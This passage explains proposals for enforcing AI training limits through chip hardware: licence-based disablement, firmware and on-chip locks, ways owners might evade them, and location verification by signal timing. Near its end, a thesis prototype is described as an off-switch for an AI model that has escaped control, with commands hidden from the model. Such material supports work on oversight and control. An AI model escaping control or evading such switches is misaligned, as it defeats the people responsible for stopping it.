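# Remote Chip Disablement and Hardware Licensing as Ways to Stop Unauthorized AI Training Without Force

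## What does it mean to enforce AI rules through the chip?

Remote chip disablement is a proposed way to enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI) by letting an authority remotely stop AI chips from working. The authority would either send a chip a shutdown signal or withhold its next digital licence, a signed message that allows a named chip a set amount of use. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and are also called accelerators or GPUs. The rule is usually a limit on frontier training runs, which use thousands of AI chips to produce the most capable models of their time. Supporters see remote disablement as a way to stop a forbidden run without sanctions, sabotage or bombs.

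Governments do not usually enforce rules through a machine's hardware. The case for doing so with AI rests on some unusual features of how companies make it.

### Why the chip

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and of these only computing power comes as a physical object. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the argument in full. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Only one user can occupy a chip at a time, and whoever has physical possession of it can unplug it. Officials can also count chips, and a large number in one place is hard to hide because of the power they use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than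 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling.

Few firms can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the large majority of them, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Chip design is less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, but the market also includes other kinds of AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks five big designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and its *Data Insights* put shipments of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A lock on Nvidia's products alone would therefore leave many AI chips uncovered, and Huawei has no obvious reason to fit an American lock.

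Rules on high-end AI chips for data centres would leave most electronics unaffected. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Remote disablement is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, the usual term for any feature of a chip, its firmware or its casing that reports on or restricts how people use the chip.

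### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and somebody attempts one anyway. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's advertised peak at the 16-bit precision common in training, a reasonable allowance for the time chips in a big cluster spend waiting for data and for one another. Then:

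10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The developer can use those chip-days at different rates. About 29,000 chips would finish the run in 100 days, 290,000 in ten days, and 2,900 in a little under three years. So a cap on the number of chips slows a patient developer down but doesn't stop the run, unless the cap comes with a limit on time or total operations.

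A cluster of 29,000 chips would draw about 37 megawatts, based on the power figures that Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's eight-chip servers. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) mentions prices of tens of thousands of dollars per chip, so the chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total. That is far beyond a hobbyist's means but well within those of a state or a large company.

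The number looks small against the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million. The forbidden run needs roughly one chip in 700. A scheme that kept control of 99.8% of the AI chips sold by then could still lose enough for this run.

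The 10²⁶ threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models at 10²⁵, which in the example means 2,900 chips for 100 days. The lower threshold may now be more informative, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulation of large developers to start at 10²⁵ because a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 29,000-chip run is therefore a unit of measurement, and a dangerous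 model might need only a fraction of that computation.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

Every AI chip relies on firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, to start and control it. Whoever decides which firmware may run has considerable control over what the chip does, so many of the proposed locks start by restricting the firmware.

They use pairs of numbers called keys. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature, a short string of data attached to a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot forge one. If even one character of the message changes, the signature no longer matches. RSA, the algorithm that the US government failed to contain, is one way to do this.

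In secure boot, the manufacturer signs the chip's firmware. Each time the chip powers on, code fixed permanently in it checks the signature using a public key built in at the factory. Altered firmware fails the check and does not load.

In attestation, the chip signs a message and an outside server checks the signature. Each chip leaves the factory with its own private key. The server sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs and returns that number with a fingerprint of its current firmware. The new number prevents anyone from reusing an earlier reply. A valid reply is good evidence of which chip answered and what firmware it is running, but does not by itself show whether the owner is using the chip to train a chatbot or forecast the weather.

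A digital licence borrows the secure-boot check. The authoriser, meaning the company, regulator or group of states that holds the keys, signs a message naming one chip and one allowance of use. The chip tests the signature and runs until the allowance is gone. Copying the message to a second chip achieves nothing, since it names the first. (An export licence is a different thing altogether, a government's permission to ship goods abroad.)

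*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that similar features already keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, let Google verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and help some multiplayer games catch cheats. The report also concedes that engineers did not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. An owner intent on a forbidden training run has that access from the start.

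### Reporting, restricting and disabling

People discussing "kill switches" often conflate three functions that need different mechanisms. Reporting tells an outsider something about a chip, such as its location. Restricting limits what a working chip is allowed to do. Disabling stops the chip from running at all.

In the example of the 29,000 chips, a company buys them for a declared cloud business in Malaysia and secretly moves them to a country where export rules forbid them. If the chips can only report, servers at known locations time the chips' signed replies and establish that they cannot be in Malaysia. The regulator then knows about the breach, but the training run continues until someone intervenes. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, mainly concerns this reporting function.

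If the chips carry a restriction, they still work in the wrong country, but only in groups too small to be much use for frontier training. O'Gara and colleagues describe one way to do this, using encrypted links between chips to limit how many can be connected. If the authoriser can disable the chips, it declines to renew their licences and all 29,000 stop working, which also ends any other tasks they were running.

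Disabling is the bluntest of these tools and in one respect the simplest, because the authoriser needs no information about the workload. But because it ignores the workload, it also stops legitimate work on the same cluster, such as a hospital's records system. A restriction can be more selective, but it requires hardware that can distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, which is much harder to build. Reporting is the least intrusive, but it leaves the hard part of making anyone stop to other means.

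The functions also rely on each other. In the CNAS scheme, the authoriser could refuse a licence to an owner who obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or who would not go through a legally required verification. The second ground for refusal matters because an owner with something to hide has good reason to block the chip's reports, and the prospect of losing the licence is an incentive to let them through.

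Other papers classify these mechanisms differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, while O'Gara and colleagues use the categories of visibility and enforcement. Both schemes put restricting and disabling under one heading. Keeping them separate is useful in practice because buyers are likely to see them very differently. A foreign government might well accept chips that cannot join a cluster of 50,000 but refuse chips that an official in another country can switch off overnight.

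They also differ in how ready they are for use. Ansari rates one form of monitoring, the billing and usage records of cloud companies, as deployable now. On-chip counters that meter operations still need research and development, and enforcement embedded in the hardware is among the least mature items on the list.

### Between the export ban and the air strike

The mildest tool a government already has for stopping a training run in another country is refusing to sell the chips. But an export ban works only before the sale, and bans can change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how US licensing reopened a route for selling China the H200, a more capable successor to the H100. If the US closes that route again, the chips already delivered will remain in China.

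Inspections can continue after chips are sold. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, sometimes checks buyers before it grants an export licence, and afterwards makes end-use checks and onsite reviews. Inspectors need to know where a site is and be allowed in. Sastry and colleagues note that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are training there. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 giant sites, running or under construction, that together hold only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. A 29,000-chip training run would also fit comfortably in a much smaller site.

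Sabotage and military strikes are the most forceful options. They work on any chip and need no cooperation from its manufacturer. But they destroy property, may kill people and invite retaliation.

Disabling chips remotely falls in between. It works after the chips are sold, as an inspection does, but nobody has to cross a border. Like a strike, it deprives owners of their machines against their will, but a new licence can restore the chips. Whether international law would treat it as a use of force is a separate question. The lock has to be in place before the dispute begins, either in the silicon or in firmware that the owner has agreed to install, whereas a saboteur can start planning once the training run is discovered.

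This middle option would add little for most of the world's AI chips. Since 2022, 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the global total in late 2025. If one of those companies hosted a forbidden run on American soil, a court order would stop it without special circuitry. The lock is for chips that no friendly court can reach, because smugglers moved them or because the local government is behind the run.

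### Where the proposals came from

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to define which chips were covered, and it revised the rules in October 2023. Such controls do not themselves provide three abilities that Ansari says they take for granted: verifying who uses a chip after the sale and for what, noticing when it is moved on through a third country, and keeping the buyer from getting the same computing power through a rented cloud service.

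In January 2024, CNAS proposed that every high-performance data-centre chip carry a hardened security module. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew that licence periodically, much as software firms renew product keys. CNAS also argued that chips with enforceable conditions would reduce the need for sweeping bans that shut American firms out of their markets. O'Gara and colleagues later made a similar case more cautiously, adding that governments might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before they rolled back any controls.

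Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, addressed the same problem in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). According to Ansari, the RAND team observed that the H100 already contains counters for its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, and that added logic could keep those counts below a licensed maximum. Ansari thinks this is the cheapest approach but also the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. By December 2024, a further report from CNAS (2024) was presenting hardware-enabled mechanisms as a way to avoid choosing between export controls and intrusive surveillance.

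The purpose has expanded since those first papers. CNAS saw export enforcement as the promising near-term use and international agreements on large-scale training as a later one. A reseller who diverts a few crates of chips for profit is a much weaker opponent than a state that wants a frontier model and has its own laboratories. CNAS accounted for this difference by distinguishing minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. If inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks, but otherwise the chip has to resist tampering.

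CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari, citing the same research, adds four years for the chips to spread widely. If the work had started when the report came out, chips with such locks would come into wide use between the middle of 2029 and the start of 2032.

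## How does a chip that needs a licence work?

The slow part of the CNAS plan is deploying new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, tried to avoid this step by putting the lock in firmware, which a manufacturer could add to chips that customers already own. The design uses offline licensing, in which a chip stops or slows when its digital licence runs out, even without an internet connection. CNAS had suggested a similar stopgap for chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling.

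Petrie guessed that a team could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips could be running it within a year. The guess is rough because manufacturers publish little about how their chips work internally. The job is fairly small because the firmware only has to count, without distinguishing one kind of work from another. Petrie thinks this makes it easier to write than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

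### From power-on to halt

Take one of the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example and suppose that it carries Petrie's firmware. When its owner switches it on, this happens:

1. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's non-volatile memory, the kind that keeps its contents when the power is off. A licence is a small file with a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles, all under the authoriser's signature.
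3. The firmware makes four checks. The device ID must match the chip's own. The licence ID must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible number (a negative one fails). And the signature must match the authoriser's public key, which is part of the firmware.
4. If a check fails, the chip sends an error message asking for a licence and does no computing until it has a valid one.
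5. If all four pass, the firmware records the licence ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The chip now works normally while the meter counts down by one for each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and the firmware goes back to step 2.

The firmware records the licence before the chip starts work, so that an owner can't cut the power on the last day and load the same licence again.

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, and an H100 under load ticks between 1.7 and 2 billion times a second:

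10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

A licence lasts about six days. The 100-day run would need 15 to 18 licences per chip, or around half a million for the whole cluster. If the authoriser stopped signing, all the chips would halt within a week unless the owner had stored spare licences.

Switching a chip off erases the unused part of its licence, so an owner who restarts a chip on the second day loses the remaining four days. Petrie accepts this waste for the sake of security. The chip could only keep its balance without power if it had memory that its firmware can rewrite but its owner cannot, which is harder to provide than memory that only counts upwards. A big cluster restarts chips often, so each chip would need several licences on hand.

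Licensing a chip doesn't need a live connection. The owner of an isolated cluster could collect the device IDs, email them to the authoriser from another building and carry the licences back on a memory stick. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware rules can cover sites kept off the internet because the chip can check a licence locally and the owner can renew it by physical delivery. NVIDIA already licenses some software this way. A customer with a disconnected site downloads licences from the company's portal and uploads them by hand to a local server.

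### Forged, copied and reused licences

The signature check catches a forged licence, so an owner might try replacing the authoriser's public key with their own. But the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains this key, so changing it makes secure boot fail. The lock therefore depends on two private keys staying secret. A thief could use the authoriser's key to sign licences for any chip, or the manufacturer's key to sign firmware without the lock. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge it.

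The device ID stops an owner from getting a licence for one honest-looking chip and loading it onto all 29,000.

Reuse is harder to prevent. The firmware rejects any licence whose ID is not higher than the last one it recorded, but that works only if the owner can't tamper with the record. Ordinary flash memory is easy to write to from outside. In what security engineers call a replay attack, an owner could copy the memory's contents on Monday, run the chip until Saturday, then restore Monday's contents, leaving no trace of the week's licence. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because Monday's record had a valid signature too.

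Petrie's remedy is to use eFuses, tiny links in the chip that a current can permanently burn out. Each used licence burns one, so the count of used licences can only go up. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses, a chip on six-day licences would run out after about 600 days. To cover a five-year working life, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and the authoriser would have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to stop.

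A chip without suitable memory can get round this by generating a request containing fresh random data each time it starts, and having the authoriser sign it. An old reply won't match a new request, so the chip needs no record of past licences. However, it does need a new reply from the authoriser at every start.

An owner could also install older firmware, which has the manufacturer's genuine signature but no lock. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip keeps a minimum version number in permanent memory, where it can be raised but not lowered, and won't load anything older. This protection only works on chips whose owners have installed the new firmware and raised the number. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy export approval for the next order, and using attestation to check that the owner has installed it. That gives a cloud company a strong reason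 to comply. Somebody who already has 29,000 chips and is planning a forbidden training run would do better to skip the update, so the firmware lock is a much more credible safeguard on new chips than on those already sold.

A bug in any signed release causes the same problem. Chips that still accept that version can keep using it forever, however quickly the manufacturer issues a fix.

An owner who expects trouble can also hoard licences by requesting them early and keeping them. Petrie proposes that the authoriser issue more only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

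Petrie thinks an H100 could do all this today, but the evidence is thin. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 describes secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs secure non-volatile memory to hold the minimum version number, so the H100 must have some. The inference is fair, but it doesn't show how much of that memory is free or whether the chip's attestation reports already include the version number, and only Nvidia could easily answer those questions.

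### Why the chip stops when it hears nothing

A remote shutdown signal, which is what most people picture as a kill switch, would not stop an owner running a forbidden training job. The owner would unplug the cluster from the internet and put it in a shielded room, where the signal could not reach it. Industrial kill switches don't have this problem because the plant's owner wants them to work. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues describe examples in *AI Kill Switches* (2026): safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt the process when they detect hazardous conditions.

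Offline licensing uses a dead-man's switch, which shuts a device down unless permission keeps arriving, instead of an "off" signal. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. With a dead-man's switch, an owner who blocks all messages also blocks the next licence. The authoriser only has to be careful about whose requests it approves. It doesn't have to find the chips or even know that they are missing.

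The drawback is that law-abiding owners also lose the use of their chips if a cable breaks or the licence server fails for long enough. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Losing the authoriser's private key would be worse, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip that depended on it. The scheme therefore needs encrypted backups of the key in several countries, or at least several buildings.

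### Ten thousand small locks

The firmware design has one meter, one licence check and one routine that halts the chip. An attacker who gets past any one of them can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design therefore builds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the silicon. Each block checks for a digital licence and disables one necessary function of the chip if it finds none.

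That function can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. The block does the routing itself, so an attacker can't remove it without leaving the packets unrouted. If the blocks in one part of the chip stop, the whole computation gives wrong results.

To get permission, a block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who forwards them to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

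The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on. This prevents the replay attack on the firmware design, because there is no stored balance to restore and no list of used licences to erase. Old licences don't work either, since the restarted block has a new nonce. The chip holds only a public key, so an attacker who reads out all of its contents learns no secret.

All this takes surprisingly little room. Published circuits can handle this kind of signature with about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each. The random number generator and the rest of the block add a few thousand transistors:

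9,000 × 4 = 36,000, or about 40,000 transistors per block

10,000 blocks × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

4 × 10⁸ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰ transistors in an H100) = 0.5%

The 0.5% is a share of the chip's transistors, which Petrie treats as a share of its area. The cost of the design effort is harder to estimate. Engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into some of the densest circuitry in existence without slowing it down, and a faulty block could stop a licensed chip from working.

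Random nonces are only safe if they don't repeat. If one did, the owner could answer it with an old licence. A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. Petrie imagines a million chips getting two licences per block per day for five years:

10,000 blocks × 10⁶ chips × 2 × 1,825 days ≈ 3.6 × 10¹³ licences

3.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻²⁵

A new nonce has about one chance in 10²⁵ of matching any licence ever issued to any chip. An attacker who had every licence and could draw a billion nonces a second would have only about three chances in a billion of finding a match in a year. (Petrie multiplies by 1,000 blocks in a footnote, but the printed total fits 10,000. With 1,000, these chances would be ten times smaller.)

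The generator is the weak point, because the calculation no longer applies if an attacker can make its output less random. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that use none. These blocks would form each nonce from a permanent block ID and a counter, burning one fuse per licence. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 fuses per block.

Copies of the same circuit also share its flaws, so one flaw could compromise all 10,000 identical blocks. Petrie wants a mixture of block designs for this reason too. Some blocks would use signature methods that resist quantum computers, and others would share a secret key with the authoriser. One type uses no cryptography. The manufacturer burns 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence has to contain the bits at those positions.

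Each such licence reveals up to 50 of the secret bits, so Petrie issues them monthly and allows for about 100 over five years. Together they reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the secret. An attacker who had kept all of those bits would know about 25 of the 50 needed for the next licence and have to guess the rest, which takes roughly 2²⁵ (34 million) tries. If the block accepts one try a second, this takes about a year.

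Ansari compares this layout with FlexHEG, which puts a separate rule-checking processor beside the AI chip in a protected enclosure. In Ansari's view, the embedded blocks benefit from redundancy but are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The enclosure is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Petrie's transistor count doesn't show whether a well-equipped state could edit thousands of blocks on thousands of chips, which is a question for specialists in attacking hardware.

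Licensing blocks also takes far more licences than licensing firmware. The 29,000 chips would need 29,000 firmware licences per renewal, but 290 million block licences at 10,000 blocks each. A few servers could sign that many, but data security is a harder problem. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which at 16 bytes each is enough for some 600 blocks; 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. That is very little data for a data centre, but operators who keep a cluster off the internet do so to stop anything getting out. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file could not tell a nonce from an encrypted piece of a stolen model.

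### What the meter should count

The RAND team divided a licensing scheme into the licence, the meter and the throttling action, which is what happens when the allowance runs out. Petrie's firmware meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest measure of time in use, which is easy to write into a rule. A chip probably also has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one.

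The rules usually count operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour total operations as the trigger for a pause on training because other measures, such as memory traffic and the speed of links between chips, are more complex and variable. An authoriser can convert between cycles and operations only approximately. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles covers between 2 × 10²⁰ and 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who trained at the lower precision could get up to twice as many operations from the same licence. An idle chip uses up cycles without doing any operations.

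O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on the RAND work, list what several other meters would follow. Each has its own way round.

| Meter | What it follows | How an owner could get more from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip is in use | Use lower-precision arithmetic; keep the chip busier |
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Move work to the integer circuits |
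| Memory transfers | Model weights, intermediate results and training data | Reuse data already on the chip |
| Traffic between chips | Training or running a model across many chips | Compress the messages or send fewer |
| Energy | How hard the chip is working | Run it at a slower, more efficient speed |

An owner would find it harder to cheat several meters than one. For example, a developer who moved work from the floating-point circuits to the integer ones would still use cycles and energy. Petrie would also have the chip discard the rest of its allowance if the readings disagreed, to deter tampering. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would lose the allowance too, but with six-day licences would lose at most six days.

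Counting cycles seems accurate enough for a plain on-off switch. The authoriser is deciding whether a chip should run this week, and an error of a factor of two in the number of operations makes little difference to that decision. The same error would matter a great deal under a treaty that capped each country's total training.

Each embedded block instead counts the operations it performs. A block that routes data would count packets, and one that adds would count additions. The authoriser would presumably need to set a different allowance for each type of block, or the busiest blocks would use up their allowance and stop the chip while the others still had plenty left.

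### Stopping or slowing

Petrie's firmware halts the chip completely. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity until its owner gets a new licence. If the cluster also runs a hospital's records, slowing it down would be much less dangerous than shutting it off. An authoriser may also be more willing to act if a mistake would only slow the system down.

A slowdown would have to be drastic to be as effective as a halt. The 29,000-chip run takes 100 days at full speed. At half speed it takes 200 days, which a determined developer would accept. At a tenth it takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years. At a hundredth it takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and by then nobody would want the model. The developer could also make up for the lost speed with more chips. At a tenth of normal speed, 290,000 chips would finish in the original 100 days, which is conceivable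 for a large state. At a hundredth, it would take 2.9 million. A slowdown that severe might affect the hospital almost as much as a halt.

A more selective option is to slow one function of the chip and leave the rest alone. O'Gara and colleagues give memory transfers as an example. Slowing them should hurt AI work more than most other tasks, because AI work moves huge amounts of data in and out of memory. In *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Malek (2026) tried a similar approach, cutting different parts of the memory system in a simulated GPU to see which cuts did the most damage. Malek chose the shared memory banks, which are small, fast stores that feed the chip's cores. With fewer banks, less data reaches the cores at a time. Malek then designed a circuit that removes banks while the chip is running. The circuit handles only the throttling and includes no licence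 or meter, but it suggests that engineers could build the slowdown into hardware instead of relying on firmware.

### What exists so far

Neither of Petrie's two designs comes with a working chip, and the estimates of development time, transistor count and difficulty of attack are calculations that nobody has yet tested on an AI chip. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS version, by then more than two and a half years old, as a proposal whose underlying technology needed hardening.

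The nearest thing to a prototype is in another Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*. Forzani (2026) wrote an off-switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits and tested it on two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and turned computing off and on as intended. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and check a command in about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at an H100's speed.

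That supports one part of Petrie's argument, that a cryptographic check takes very little silicon. But Forzani's switch acts only on an "off" command, so it has the problem that licences avoid. It is meant for an AI model that has escaped control, with a trusted monitor outside the model and an owner who wants the switch to work. Forzani hides the command in ordinary-looking sentences so that the model processing them won't recognise it, but reports that the sentences are statistically odd enough to detect. The circuit also stores a secret key, which a hostile owner could try to extract.

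Companies have sold chips with licence checks. Intel On Demand, for example, made customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. Its lock could be much weaker than one meant to stop unauthorized AI training, because a customer without a licence still had a working processor and hardly anyone would spend millions on breaking into the extra features. Intel has since wound the programme down, archiving its public code in November 2025 and taking most of the documents off its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*.

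Nvidia's Sentry, which the press calls a kill switch, is different from a chip licence. It can isolate a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds, as Lacsina (2026) reported in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Sentry protects a data centre's operator from the software running there, whereas Petrie's lock would protect other people from the operator, an idea Nvidia has been hostile to. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that built-in kill switches create "single points of failure", and it accepts remote controls only as optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's view matters more than most because secure boot on an H100 will load only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

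## Can a chip prove where it is?

One obvious reason for an authoriser to refuse a digital licence is that the chip has left the country where its owner said it would be. Licensing alone doesn't reveal this, because someone could read the device IDs off the 29,000 chips in Shanghai and email them to the authoriser from Kuala Lumpur.

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* by Tavenner and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. That would be enough for about fifteen training runs of 29,000 chips each. The estimate comes from a statistical model and is very uncertain, because nobody can count the shipments that go unnoticed.

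The leading proposal for finding such chips is delay-based location verification. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby.

### Timing a reply

Suppose an owner has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and there is a landmark server in the city. The check has four steps:

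1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back, as in attestation.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is simple:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

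200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip can't be further away than that, but it may be much closer, since traffic or a detour could have delayed the reply. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replies to Kuala Lumpur within 15 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. The time the chip spends signing also counts as travel time, and each millisecond of it adds 100 km to the bound, so a slow chip can only look further away than it is.

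A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because a dishonest owner can add delay but can't get below the true travel time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time one-sided evidence for this reason. A regulator therefore has to put the burden of proof on the owner, so that a chip passes only if it answers a nearby landmark within a set time. If the 29,000 chips were in Shanghai, a test from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would show only that they had failed to prove they were in Malaysia. Proving that they had left would take a fast reply to a landmark near their real location, such as one in Hong Kong.

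Brass and Aarne worked through a similar case in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that later proposals build on. They used real ping times to a data centre in Osaka. From Tokyo, a signal took 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts a chip there within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. Part of North Korea is also inside that circle, but they thought its internet links were too poor for so quick a reply. From Shanghai, a signal took 24.24 milliseconds each way, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km away, but the larger circle includes much of China, so the chip fails the check and an investigator has a reason to look for it.

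Radio and laser signals can travel faster than light does in fibre, but not faster than light in a vacuum. Using the vacuum speed in the formula therefore gives a maximum distance that is physically impossible to beat, but raises it from 1,000 km to 1,500 km for the same 10-millisecond reply. When IAPS applied the vacuum speed to real ping times, the results suggested that chips close to a landmark might fail to prove they were close more than half the time.

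### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's reply puts the chip inside a circle, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The size of this overlap depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is and how directly traffic travels between it and the chip.

Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, though the direct distance is about 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A 356-millisecond delay gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out any location on Earth.

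Alpay and Alpay's measurements of rented GPUs show how much precision depends on the distance to the nearest landmark. For a machine in Sofia, their smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The area where all the circles overlapped excluded New York, Mumbai and seven other distant cities, but not Reykjavik. For a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, they used a public network of measurement probes. One probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of it. These tests timed the network path to the host computer without a signed reply from the chip, and nobody was trying to cheat. They are therefore a guide to how precisely a machine can be located over the internet, and an enforcement system would probably do somewhat worse.

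Engineers can shrink the circles by calibrating them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, describes how. The landmarks first ping one another across known distances, and engineers plot distance against delay. They then draw a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below, and treat it as the maximum distance for a given delay. To measure a chip, each landmark pings it about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply. But about one measurement in twenty lies above the curve, and in those cases the circle can leave out the chip's true location.

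| Test | Landmarks used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo data centre (IAPS) | 1 | Within 933 km of Osaka |
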